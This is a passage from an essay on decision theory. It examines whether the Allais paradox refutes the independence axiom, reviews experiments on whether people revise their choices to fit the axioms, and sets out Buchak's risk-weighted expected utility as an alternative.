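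The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the same reply in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. He wrote that the preferences can be rational if getting nothing would be especially disappointing when there was only a 1% chance of it. But then $0 with the extra disappointment is a different outcome from plain $0, so the person hasn't broken independence.

Writing d for the utility of $0 with the extra disappointment, the two choices now require

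0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01d

and

0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M).

These conditions no longer contradict each other if d is low enough. If u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 1.2, the second condition holds because 0.12 is greater than 0.11, and the first requires d to be below −1. The disappointment would have to be so bad that the person would prefer getting nothing without disappointment to an even chance of getting $1M or getting nothing and being disappointed.

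That is a lot of disappointment, and many people who prefer gamble 1 may not expect to feel so bad. With u($5M) = 1.11, d only has to be below −0.1, so the explanation is more plausible for someone who barely prefers gamble 4. The reply has some content once we name the feeling, because we can then ask how strong the feeling would have to be and whether the person would really have it.

Disappointment is easily confused with regret. A person is disappointed when their gamble turns out worse than it might have, and regrets their choice when the other gamble would have turned out better. If the 1% result comes up, someone who took gamble 2 gets nothing but would have had $1 million from gamble 1, and someone who took gamble 4 gets nothing but would have had $1 million from gamble 3. Although the first person turned down a guaranteed million, regret over the amount missed is the same in both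 cases.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan explain the Allais pattern by regret, but they assume that each gamble depends on a separate draw. They also leave the outcomes as sums of money and put the regret into the rule for choosing, so that a person picks the option with less expected regret. Their explanation works only if the regret of getting nothing instead of $5 million is greater than the regret of getting nothing instead of $1 million plus the regret of getting $1 million instead of $5 million.

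For example, let these three regrets be 13, 11 and 1. Gamble 1 carries a 10% chance of a regret of 1, so its expected regret is 0.10. Gamble 2 carries a 1% chance of a regret of 11, so its expected regret is 0.11. The person therefore takes gamble 1. With separate draws, gamble 3 carries an 8.9% chance of getting nothing while gamble 4 pays $5 million, and a 1.1% chance of getting $1 million while gamble 4 pays $5 million, so its expected regret is about 1.17. Gamble 4 carries a 9.9% chance of getting nothing while gamble 3 pays $1 million, so its expected regret is about 1.09. The person therefore takes gamble 4.

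If one draw settles both gambles, as in the table, the expected regrets in the second pair are again 0.10 and 0.11, and the person switches to gamble 3. So the regret explanation depends on how the outcomes of the two gambles are connected, which a list of each gamble's outcomes and probabilities doesn't show. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan report that people choose more in line with expected utility when they see the gambles in three columns. They accept that their rule violates independence, so they treat regret as a reason to give up the axiom. Thornley, however, takes disappointment as a reason to think that nobody has violated it.

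### The charge of emptiness

Kendiukhov objected that Thornley's reply, like Fallenstein's remedy of writing whatever a person cares about into the outcomes, can be made to fit any choices. In Allais's problem, we need only give the $0 in gamble 2 and the $0 in gamble 4 different names. We can then choose a utility for each that fits whatever the person does.

In a footnote added after publication, Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes two versions of the axiom. The abstract version lets outcomes include feelings, the method of randomising and the history of the decision, which makes it "unfalsifiable and therefore normatively inert". The applied version restricts outcomes to tangible things such as money, goods or years of life. This version has content, and Kendiukhov holds that the Allais pattern falsifies it. He suspects that defenders rely on the applied version when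 they give advice and retreat to the abstract one when someone objects.

The complaint about switching between versions is fair. A financial adviser can't call a client irrational on the evidence of choices about money alone and then, when challenged, say that independence was never about money. But the applied version could be a claim about how people choose between sums of money or about how they ought to. People's choices can refute the first claim, but they refute the second only if they are also rational. If they are rational because of disappointment, the mistake was to assume that only money mattered.

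It is harder to answer the objection that a rule nobody can violate is useless as a rule, and this objection applies to other axioms too. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home.

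Maurice seems to have circular preferences. He can answer that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences are no longer circular. If any difference is enough to make two outcomes distinct, neither transitivity nor independence constrains preferences. Kendiukhov, who calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial, therefore can't reject independence for this reason alone and keep transitivity. Both axioms need some limit on how outcomes can be redescribed.

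### Broome's constraint

Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If Maurice's cowardice is a good reason to care which trip he turned down, staying at home counts as two outcomes and his preferences are not circular. If it isn't a good reason, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are irrational.

The same test applies to the two ways of getting $0. If the disappointment makes it rational to prefer the $0 that comes without it, the outcomes are different and the Allais preferences satisfy independence. If nothing about the outcomes makes such a preference rational, they are the same and the Allais preferences are irrational. Broome concludes that nobody can rationally violate the axiom. This answers the charge that the axiom is empty, because people could still violate it by choosing gambles 1 and 4 when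 no difference in the outcomes justifies that choice.

But the constraint gives this result only after we have decided what it is rational to care about. Suppose Ana chooses gambles 1 and 4. She would feel no worse about losing in one case than in the other, and once the draw is over, she doesn't care how likely a loss was. But when she chooses, she gives special weight to removing the last bit of risk. We still have to decide whether it is rational for her to prefer getting nothing after a 90% chance of nothing to getting nothing after a 1% chance.

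If we say yes, Ana satisfies independence, but so would someone with almost any attitude to risk, because the risk now counts as part of the outcome. This also causes trouble for the theorem, because VNM's axioms apply to every mixture of outcomes, including one with a 50% chance of "nothing, after a 1% chance of nothing". No such gamble could exist, because the description fixes the chance at 1%. Disappointment doesn't raise this problem, because a person could feel equally low for some other reason, so we can imagine a lottery that leads to this feeling with any probability.

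If we say no, Ana violates independence. Our reason would be that once someone has ended up with nothing, it doesn't matter how probable that was. A critic could accept this about outcomes and still let Ana care about the probability when she compares whole gambles. To fault her, we need the further claim that whatever doesn't matter in any single outcome can't matter in the gamble as a whole, which is very close to independence. Broome's constraint therefore gives the axiom content but gives a critic no new reason to accept it.

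The constraint also moves the argument away from self-defeat, the main sense of a coherence condition. Broome asks which preferences a person may rationally have, and he accepts that rationality sometimes requires indifference between two things. A defender who wants to stay closer to the person's own standards could count two outcomes as different only if the person actually prefers one to the other. Ana cares about neither the feeling nor the history once the draw is over, so on this test all her $0 outcomes are the same, and she violates independence.

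This version avoids judging Ana's tastes, but it is hard to apply to Maurice. Nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home having turned down the mountains and staying at home having turned down Rome, since he can't turn down a trip he was never offered. We would have to take his word for the preference, and anyone accused of circular preferences could defend themselves with a similar report. The test gives a clear answer for Ana because she admits she has no such preference, but it still doesn't show that her violation leaves her worse off.

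### A choice whose result nobody learns

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* proposed a test to separate disappointment from a concern with risk. The prizes, in millions of euros, would go to a charity that the chooser values, and the chooser would be certain never to learn the result, so nobody could be disappointed by a loss. If people still chose gambles 1 and 4, the commenter suggested, we could conclude that they violate independence. Nobody in the discussion knew of such an experiment.

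One reader said they would still make the Allais choices, because the charity they had in mind needed the money and a sure million was too much to risk. They would choose gambles 2 and 4 if the charity already had plenty. In another version, where $10 or $50 went to a friend, a participant also took the riskier gamble both times. These are informal answers from people who knew what the question was for, so they are weak evidence of how most people would choose.

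The commenter who proposed the test worried that it might measure how the value of money to a charity falls as it gets more. That decline can affect whether someone picks gamble 1 or gamble 2, but it can't produce the Allais pattern, because no utility function is consistent with the pattern. If a second million would do a charity much less good than the first, maximizing expected utility may mean choosing gamble 1, but then it also means choosing gamble 3.

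Planning is a more serious complication. A participant said they wouldn't pay $10 for a plane ticket with a 10% chance of getting them to their destination, even if a reliable ticket cost $100, because they couldn't plan around it. Similarly, a charity that knows a million is coming can hire staff in advance, while one that knows only of a gamble has to wait, so the outcomes really do differ. To remove this difference, the experimenter would have to keep the offer secret from the charity until after the draw.

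Another comment suggested a way to tell a concern with planning from other reasons for avoiding a loss. If people value certainty because it gives them fewer possibilities to plan for, their preference should change sharply when a risk falls from 1% to zero. If they instead fear being among the few losers in a group where nearly everyone else wins, and so falling behind in competition with the winners, a fall from 2% to 1% should matter almost as much. An experimenter could vary the probabilities in this way to test a particular redescription instead of accepting whichever one fits.

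People might still feel responsible even if the offer were secret and the result unknown. Someone who chose gamble 2 might hate the thought of having cost the charity a million. But in the 1% column, choosing gamble 4 also costs the charity a million, since gamble 3 would have paid out. If people saw this and still chose gambles 1 and 4, the most likely explanation would be that they cared about the risk itself. The proposer left open whether that would count against independence or against people's instincts about risk.

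## Do people accept independence once it is explained to them?

Savage made the Allais choices when he first met the problem, but decided that one of them was wrong after rewriting the gambles as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. His table, reproduced in *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021), has columns for ticket 1, tickets 2 to 11 and tickets 12 to 100. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles in a pair, and once he set them aside, the two pairs offered the same choice. Savage kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. "In reversing my preference between Gambles 3 and 4", he wrote, "I have corrected an error".

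His change of mind suggests a test for an axiom. Researchers can show people that their choices violate it, explain why, and let them choose again. If people correct their choices as they would correct a slip in arithmetic, they accept the axiom to some extent as a standard they should meet, despite their first choices. If they understand the explanation and keep their original choices, that supports Allais, who took the considered choices of careful people as evidence of what is rational. The test bears most directly on the second sense of "coherence condition", an axiom that anyone who thinks it over will accept.

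Pawitan and Lee ask why Savage gave up gamble 4 and not gamble 1, since the sure-thing principle requires only that the two choices match. They think he had more reason to give up gamble 1. Without its prize on ticket 1, gamble 1 is worse than gamble 2, and restoring that prize changes only one ticket in a hundred. They argue that Savage's continuity axiom suggests such a small change shouldn't reverse a preference. But the axiom requires only that a small enough change leave the preference intact, and 1% may not be small enough. If so, Savage could decide which choice to change only by his own tastes.

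### Arguing with people who made the Allais choices

The first experimenters had people reconsider their choices, roughly as Savage had reconsidered his own. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) describe how Kenneth MacCrimmon in 1968 gave people problems designed to make them break several axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. In 1974 Moskowitz studied how discussing arguments for and against following independence affected Allais-type choices. That same year, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against the choices they had made.

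Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from this and later work that people often change their decisions to fit the axioms, but they report that Slovic and Tversky saw few revisions. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that Slovic and Tversky had only 29 subjects and used hypothetical choices. Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025) repeated the experiment to modern standards, and again most violations persisted after subjects saw the argument for independence.

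When an experimenter explains why a choice was inconsistent, some subjects may change it out of embarrassment, so revisions are hard to interpret. That pressure makes it more striking when subjects keep their choices, as Humphrey and Kruse's subjects did after reading Savage's own case for the axiom.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball got a different result in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2021). Without naming or explaining any axiom, they asked people to make decisions about retirement savings, describing the same risks sometimes as a single gamble and sometimes in stages. Someone who satisfies the axioms should choose the same way under each description. When people saw that their choices differed, they tended to revise them towards what independence requires. This is evidence for independence, and also for Reduction, the separate assumption that a two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent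 are the same.

### Choosing the rule before the gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people accept the axioms as general rules. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow. In the rules, coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles with prizes between $0 and $30. To give these decisions consequences, the experimenters let each selected rule make choices on the subject's behalf. For example, a subject who selected independence and then chose A over B might automatically receive the mixture of A and C instead of the mixture of B and C. Subjects who had not selected it would choose between the mixtures themselves.

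The subjects then faced 33 choices, many of them taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken the axioms. Whenever a subject's choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw the choices and the rule on one screen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. To test whether people would agree to any rule they were shown, the experimenters also offered the reverse of each axiom. Under the reverse of independence, a person who prefers A to B chooses a mixture containing B over the same mixture with A in its place.

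On average, about 85% of subjects selected each axiom and about 10% selected its reverse. In the 468 conflicts with the six axioms, subjects changed their gambles to fit the axiom 47% of the time and dropped the axiom 13% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards. But the results differed greatly between axioms. The table gives their results for three of the axioms, along with results from a shorter online experiment on independence with 500 participants.

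| Rule | Selected by | Conflicts | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity (laboratory) | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Stochastic dominance (laboratory) | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence (laboratory) | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence (online) | 75% | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse of independence (online) | 25% | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

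In the laboratory, as many people selected independence as transitivity, but they corrected violations of transitivity about twice as often as violations of independence. Selecting independence also didn't help people obey it. Online, those who selected it violated it 42% of the time, compared with 39% for those who didn't select it.

The last two rows make it harder to use these revisions to defend independence. People who had selected the axiom and people who had selected its absurd reverse changed their gambles to fit their chosen rule at the same rate. Perhaps the second group hadn't understood the rule, since Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower comprehension scores were more likely to choose the reverse. The second group's revisions might then be close to random, while the first group's were thoughtful. But the revisions alone don't show that the first group's were thoughtful,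 and a willingness to follow whatever rule one has picked would explain both rows.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data axiom by axiom, allowing for each subject having answered many questions. They found that people treat violations of transitivity as mistakes, and also violations of the menu condition, under which removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. They found no such evidence for independence or stochastic dominance. Their own online experiment, with 451 people, tested only the menu condition and confirmed the result. They also found that, of 86 papers citing the original article, 55 take it as support for the view that violations are mistakes or that people will revise towards the axioms, which is too broad a reading when the axiom is independence.

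### A version without the absurd rules

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball complained that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design pushed people towards the axioms and gave them no reason to reject one. Herweg and colleagues add that almost any rule looks sensible next to its absurd reverse. In an experiment in Bonn, they therefore offered only the real axioms and called them "choice assistants" instead of rules. Their 237 main subjects later saw all their choices about one axiom together and could revise any of them, whether or not it conflicted with an axiom.

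They tested a condition called branch independence. This condition requires that if two gambles share a payoff with the same probability, replacing it with the same new payoff in both does not change which gamble a person prefers. Allais preferences violate this condition.

This time 83% selected stochastic dominance and 68% selected transitivity, but only 40% selected branch independence, compared with 82% who selected Nielsen and Rehbeck's version of it in their laboratory. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say what caused the drop, but if support for a condition halves when researchers present it differently, the condition is not self-evident to most people.

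Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended by endorsing the axiom and making all the relevant choices fit it, and as intentional if the person ended by rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Of the violations that were clearly one or the other, 91% were intentional for branch independence, 73% for transitivity and 45% for dominance. If we follow Nielsen and Rehbeck and ignore everyone who hadn't selected the axiom at the start, the figures fall to about 63%, 43% and 13%. The shares therefore depend heavily on which people are counted, but branch independence has the highest share of intentional violations either way.

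"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these subjects' choices. A person can turn down a choice assistant because they prefer to choose for themselves, and Nielsen and Rehbeck cite evidence that people generally dislike having choices made for them. Still, these subjects had seen which option the assistant would have picked, and they kept their own choice. The result is also a problem for critics who reject independence but keep transitivity because of what people accept, since most of the clear violations of transitivity were intentional too.

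Whether people obey dominance depends heavily on whether they can see what it requires. In one problem from Herweg and colleagues, two gambles each offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first offered a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance. Both paid nothing otherwise, so the first dominated the second. The prizes were tied to numbered outcomes and displayed so that, on some numbers, the first gamble paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who feared regret might therefore take the second. Over two such problems, 52% of subjects chose a dominated gamble at least once.

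Another 112 subjects saw each gamble as a simple list of prizes and probabilities, and none chose a dominated gamble. Yet 47% violated branch independence, compared with 40% of the main group, who could see how the outcomes lined up. People obeyed dominance once it was easy to see, but many violated branch independence however the gambles were presented.

### Preference or noise?

The Allais pattern is easy to reproduce. Pawitan and Lee note that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky confirmed it in many surveys in the 1970s. But people also choose differently when they meet the same problem twice, so some violations may come from carelessness or near-indifference rather than from an attitude to risk. Random slips like these need not cancel out in the common-ratio problem.

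An expected utility maximiser with u($0) = 0, u($40) = 0.8 and u($100) = 1 prefers a sure $40 to a 70% chance of $100, by 0.8 to 0.7. She also prefers a 10% chance of $40 to a 7% chance of $100, but only by 0.08 to 0.07. Because this gap is a tenth as large, she is more likely to choose the wrong option by mistake. If she does so 10% of the time in the first problem and 45% of the time in the second, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that she picks the sure $40 and then the 7% chance of $100, the usual common-ratio violation, is 0.9 × 0.45, or about 40%. The chance of the opposite violation is 0.1 × 0.55, or about 6%. An experimenter who tested many people like her would find frequent violations, mostly in one direction, even though everyone's preferences satisfy independence.

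This explanation fits Allais's own problem less well. Changing the shared outcome doesn't change the gap in expected utility between the options, because that outcome cancels out. If slips depend only on the size of the gap, people should choose gambles 2 and 3 by accident as often as they choose gambles 1 and 4. If many more choose 1 and 4, there must be another reason, though it could be as mundane as people making fewer errors when one option is a sure thing.

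Another way to look for noise is to have people repeat the same choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose from the same 15 sets of gambles five times, with no feedback and no explanation of any axiom. People could also decline to choose, at a small expected cost. The numbers who violated independence, transitivity and stochastic dominance all fell over the five rounds. In the last round, 40% chose in every problem as an expected utility maximiser with strict preferences would, nearly twice the share in the first.

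So some violations disappear because people get used to the task, not because of Savage's argument. But 60% still didn't fit the theory at the end. Also, every gamble in the experiment gave some chance to each of three prizes, so no option was a sure thing. The experiment couldn't show whether people would lose the attachment to certainty that Allais thought reasonable.

It is also unclear whether better reasoning leads people towards independence. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, the people who learned to maximise utility had higher cognitive scores than those who didn't. But in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored low on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to defer to the axiom. When their gambles conflicted with it, 36% of low scorers changed the gambles to fit and 17% dropped the axiom, compared with 27% and 30% of high scorers.

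### What acceptance would prove

Even if a better experiment found that nearly everyone endorsed independence and corrected their choices, we would still need to know what they had endorsed. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects approved a rule about mixtures of unspecified gambles, but the questions on which they broke it listed only the final chances of each prize. A person might think that the shared branch of a two-stage gamble shouldn't matter, but not regard the one-stage list as the same gamble. Or they might not recognise the mixture in the list, which is how Bayle and colleagues explain why people seldom correct violations of the more complicated axioms. If that explanation is right, a refusal to revise is weak evidence against an axiom. Subjects in the laboratory left half of their violations of stochastic dominance uncorrected, though even Allais accepted dominance.

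People can also endorse a rule without thinking that they must never break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck accept that a subject who finds decisions tiring may select a rule that they consider right most of the time. With prizes of at most $30, an occasional bad choice costs little. Such a subject could use independence to make their choices in the laboratory and still refuse to risk a sure million. Nielsen and Rehbeck also cite the view of Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a good general rule can conflict with a good judgment about one case, and that a person can keep both. This may be why some subjects left their conflicts unresolved, but others were probably tired, since subjects left more conflicts unresolved towards the end of the session.

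If someone who endorses independence sincerely wants all their choices to satisfy it, their Allais choices frustrate that aim, and they have a reason to correct them that doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of rationality. Savage was in this position. But the reason comes from the aim, which a person who has considered the axiom and rejected it doesn't have. To show that this person does worse by their own preferences, a defender of independence needs an argument that doesn't depend on their accepting the axiom.

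## What does a theory without independence look like?

A person who rejects independence can still rank every gamble by a definite rule. One such rule is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak sets out in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. It gives each gamble a single number, as expected utility does, and permits Allais preferences without appealing to disappointment or regret.

### Adding up the improvements

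Consider a coin toss between nothing and $100. Its expected utility is ½u($0) + ½u($100), which we can rewrite as

u($0) + ½[u($100) − u($0)].

Written this way, the toss guarantees its worst outcome and adds a 50% chance of an improvement. Buchak changes only the weight on the improvement, replacing its probability p with r(p), where r is the person's risk function. This function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1 and never fall as p rises. If r(p) = p² and the person values every dollar equally, the toss is worth $25 to them, because r(½) = ¼.

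When there are more than two outcomes, rank them from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst, then add each step up, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂))[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(at least xₙ))[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

In Buchak's example, a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The person is sure of $1, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of $2 beyond that. If utility equals dollars, the expected utility is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value is 1 + ¼ + ⅛ = 1.375.

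If the chance of doing at least that well is p, the chance that two independent draws both do at least that well is p². So by squaring the chance, this person values a gamble as if they would receive the worse of two independent draws from it.

If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If r gets steeper as p rises, an extra percentage point of probability counts for more when the improvement is already likely, and the person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. In the extreme case, r is zero until p reaches 1, and only the worst outcome matters. At the opposite extreme, r(p) = 1 for every p above zero, and only the best outcome matters.

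The ranking is essential. Suppose we squared each outcome's probability separately, multiplied it by the outcome's utility, and added the results. A coin toss between $40 and $41 would then be worth ¼ × 40 + ¼ × 41 = 20.25, so the person would prefer a sure $40, which is absurd because the toss always pays at least $40. Buchak's formula gives 40 + ¼ × 1 = 40.25. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, stresses that the weight on an outcome depends on the probability of getting something strictly better as well as on the outcome's own probability. That weight is r(the chance of doing at least that well) minus r(the chance of doing better).

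Economists discovered formulas of this kind, called rank-dependent, around the 1980s. John Quiggin published one in 1982 for gambles with given probabilities, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used rank-dependent weights in the 1992 version of prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. Such a formula can describe people's choices well even if they are choosing badly. Buchak claims that hers also captures rational choice, and Briggs (2015), reviewing her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, presents it as a rival account of ideal rationality. Her account is permissive, since she denies that rational preference requires maximising expected utility but, as Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, accepts that maximising it is enough.

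### The Allais gambles again

Let r(p) = p², u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 2. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give the values that follow from Buchak's example:

| | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $5M | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 99% | 10% | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 11% | 0% | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 10% | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 |

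The person chooses gamble 1 from the first pair and gamble 4 from the second. In both pairs, the riskier gamble adds a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million, which raises its value by 0.01. It also lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point. That reduces its value by 0.0199 in the first pair, where the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but by only 0.0021 in the second, where it falls from 11% to 10%.

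With this risk function, any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 produces Allais preferences, so the result doesn't depend on a precise choice of that value.

With these numbers, a gamble's value is (1 − p₁)² + p₃², where p₁ is the chance of nothing and p₃ the chance of $5 million. In the triangle diagram, the indifference curves are arcs of circles centred on the corner where the person is certain to get nothing. Their slope is about 20 midway between gambles 1 and 2 and about 2 midway between gambles 3 and 4. The Allais pattern requires the first slope to be above 10 and the second below it.

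The person's preferences still have much of the order that the VNM axioms require. Because every gamble gets one number, the preferences are complete and transitive, and they are continuous if r is. They also respect stochastic dominance. If gamble A gives at least as high a chance as gamble B of reaching every level, each term in A's sum is at least as large as the matching term in B's. If r always rises with p, a higher chance of reaching some level makes A strictly better. For the person who looks only at the worst outcome, r does not always rise with p, so they see no benefit in raising a 10% chance of a prize to 90%.

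### The condition that replaces independence

Chew and Wakker (1996), in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle*, identify the condition common to rank-dependent theories as Savage's sure-thing principle, restricted to comonotonic gambles. Two gambles are comonotonic if their payoffs rank the states in the same order, so if one gamble pays more in state A than in state B, the other pays at least as much in A as in B.

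The restricted principle does not apply to the Allais gambles. Gamble 2 pays nothing in the 1% column and $1 million in the 89% column, whereas gamble 3 pays $1 million in the 1% column and nothing in the 89% column. Changing the shared outcome from $1 million to nothing therefore moves the 89% column from above the 1% column to below it. If the shared outcome were instead $5 million in one version of the problem and $10 million in another, the 89% column would pay at least as much as the others in every gamble, so the principle would require the person to make the same choice in both versions.

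Buchak's own axiom concerns trade-offs. Take someone for whom utility equals dollars and r(½) = ⅓. They value a coin toss at two-thirds of its worse prize plus one-third of its better prize. Buchak uses the following four comparisons, to which this risk function assigns the values shown:

| Heads, tails | Alternative | Values |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $150 | $0, $170 | $56.67 and $56.67 |
| $110, $150 | $100, $170 | $123.33 and $123.33 |
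| $10, $50 | $0, $70 | $23.33 and $23.33 |
| $110, $50 | $100, $70 | $70 and $80 |

In the first three rows, an extra $10 on heads exactly makes up for $20 less on tails. A defender of expected utility concludes that the person should be indifferent in the fourth row too, or else they are valuing the same $10 inconsistently. Buchak replies that the $10 is worth the same throughout, but in the fourth row tails is the worse side of the coin, so the person is giving up $20 where they have least. She compares this person to someone who would take $20 from the best-off member of a group to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the reverse. Her axiom therefore requires consistent trade-offs only among gambles that rank the states in the same order.

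A second axiom rules out a different explanation, that the person thinks heads becomes more likely when it carries the worse prize. It requires that someone who would rather have the better of two prizes depend on one event than on another have the same preference for any two prizes, so their probabilities don't change with the prizes. With the remaining axioms, Buchak proves a representation theorem like VNM's. The person's preferences determine their probabilities, their risk function, and everything about their utilities except the zero and the unit.

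### Why rational people might differ

The theorem establishes that such preferences are orderly, but an orderly rule can still be foolish. Buchak argues that her rule is rational, starting from the idea that decision theory is about taking suitable means to one's ends. A person has to judge how much they value each outcome and how likely each option is to produce it. According to Buchak, they also have to decide how much weight to give to securing a decent outcome relative to the chance of a better one. Two people can agree on every value and probability and still weigh these differently. Expected utility theory requires everyone to weigh them in the same way, by setting r(p) = p.

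She illustrates the difference with two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to represent both with a utility function that flattens out as money increases, although that describes only Alice's reason.

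Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If they maximise expected utility, and an extra dollar is never worth more to them as they get richer, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, though hardly anyone is that cautious. But someone with r(½) = 0.47 who values every dollar equally would refuse the first bet and still accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,128.

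Buchak concludes that defenders of expected utility must explain why everyone has to average. One possible explanation appeals to the long run. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. If you take it many times, you will almost certainly make money, because the proportion of heads approaches one half. More generally, maximising expected utility is likely to produce the highest total over many independent choices with moderate stakes.

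Someone with r(p) = p² who values every penny equally would value one such bet at minus 15 pence and refuse it. But they would value a package of 100 such bets at about £7 and accept it. Their formula already takes account of the way risks even out over many bets. So the long run is no reason to go by the average when a choice stands alone, as a once-in-a-lifetime offer of a million might. But the long run does limit how much everyday caution the theory can support, because most small risks belong to a large collection of similar ones.

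### What is lost with the sure-thing principle

An expected utility maximiser can value each part of a gamble separately and then combine the values. Under Buchak's theory this generally doesn't work, because what a part contributes depends on the rest of the gamble.

The person with r(p) = p² values a toss between nothing and $100 at $25. If a first coin toss decides whether they get a sure $25 or a ticket for that gamble, they have a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $100. They value this offer at 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75, or $18.75, so they would rather have a sure $20, even though either result of the first toss would give them something they value at $25.

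Savage's remark about the "sane preferer" rules out this choice if a ticket counts as a consequence. Buchak can answer, as the person with the squared penalty could, that only final outcomes count as consequences, and that the person choosing cares about the prospect's overall 25% risk of nothing. This answer is consistent, but it means the person choosing can't settle the value of each ticket first and reason from those values.

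Theories that keep betweenness give up less. They require a mixture to rank between its two parts, so the toss between $25 and the ticket would be worth exactly $25. The earlier rule that scored gambles by (0.6p₂ + p₃)/(1 + p₁) keeps betweenness and still produces the common-ratio effect. Someone who thinks independence is too strict therefore need not accept every preference that Buchak permits. In *Rational risk-aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) hold that expected utility theory prohibits reasonable preferences, but that no existing alternative, including Buchak's, handles risk adequately either.

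### Putting the risk into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility theory may answer that Buchak's theory is unnecessary, because expected utility theory can accommodate the same preferences by redescribing the outcomes. For each gamble, the defender takes the difference between its expected utility and its risk-weighted value, and subtracts this from the utility of every outcome. Gamble 2 has an expected utility of 1.09 and a risk-weighted value of 0.9901, so each of its outcomes loses about 0.10. Gamble 4 has an expected utility of 0.20 and a risk-weighted value of 0.02, so each of its outcomes loses 0.18. The expected utility of each redescribed gamble then equals the risk-weighted value of the original.

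On this account, $5 million is worth about 1.90 if it comes from gamble 2 and 1.82 if it comes from gamble 4. But the person may say, as Ana did, that once the draw is over they don't care how risky it was. Buchak holds that the risk function represents how the person goes about getting what they want. It doesn't represent a belief or a desire, not even a desire for less risk. If so, the redescription attributes to them a desire they don't have.

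That reply is strong if utility measures how much someone wants things. Many philosophers think utility only summarizes preferences, in which case getting Bob's reasons wrong is not in itself a flaw. These philosophers still face the earlier problem that "$5 million from gamble 4" can't be a prize in any other gamble. And if they allow the redescription, they grant that a rational person may choose as Buchak says, and the only remaining dispute is whether to call those choices violations of independence.

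The philosopher James Joyce offers another explanation of the Allais choices that doesn't use a risk function. On his account, people give losses too much weight, and they may treat the sure million as already theirs, so that getting nothing from gamble 2 feels like a loss. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak agrees that both tendencies are irrational and that some people may make the Allais choices because of them. She cites a 2003 study by Oliver that replaced the money with health outcomes. Of 38 subjects, 14 showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those gave reasons for both choices. Two of the seven gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three mixed them. Seven people are too few to show which explanation is more common, but the same choices may well be a mistake for one person and a considered policy for another.

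### When the outcomes are whole lives

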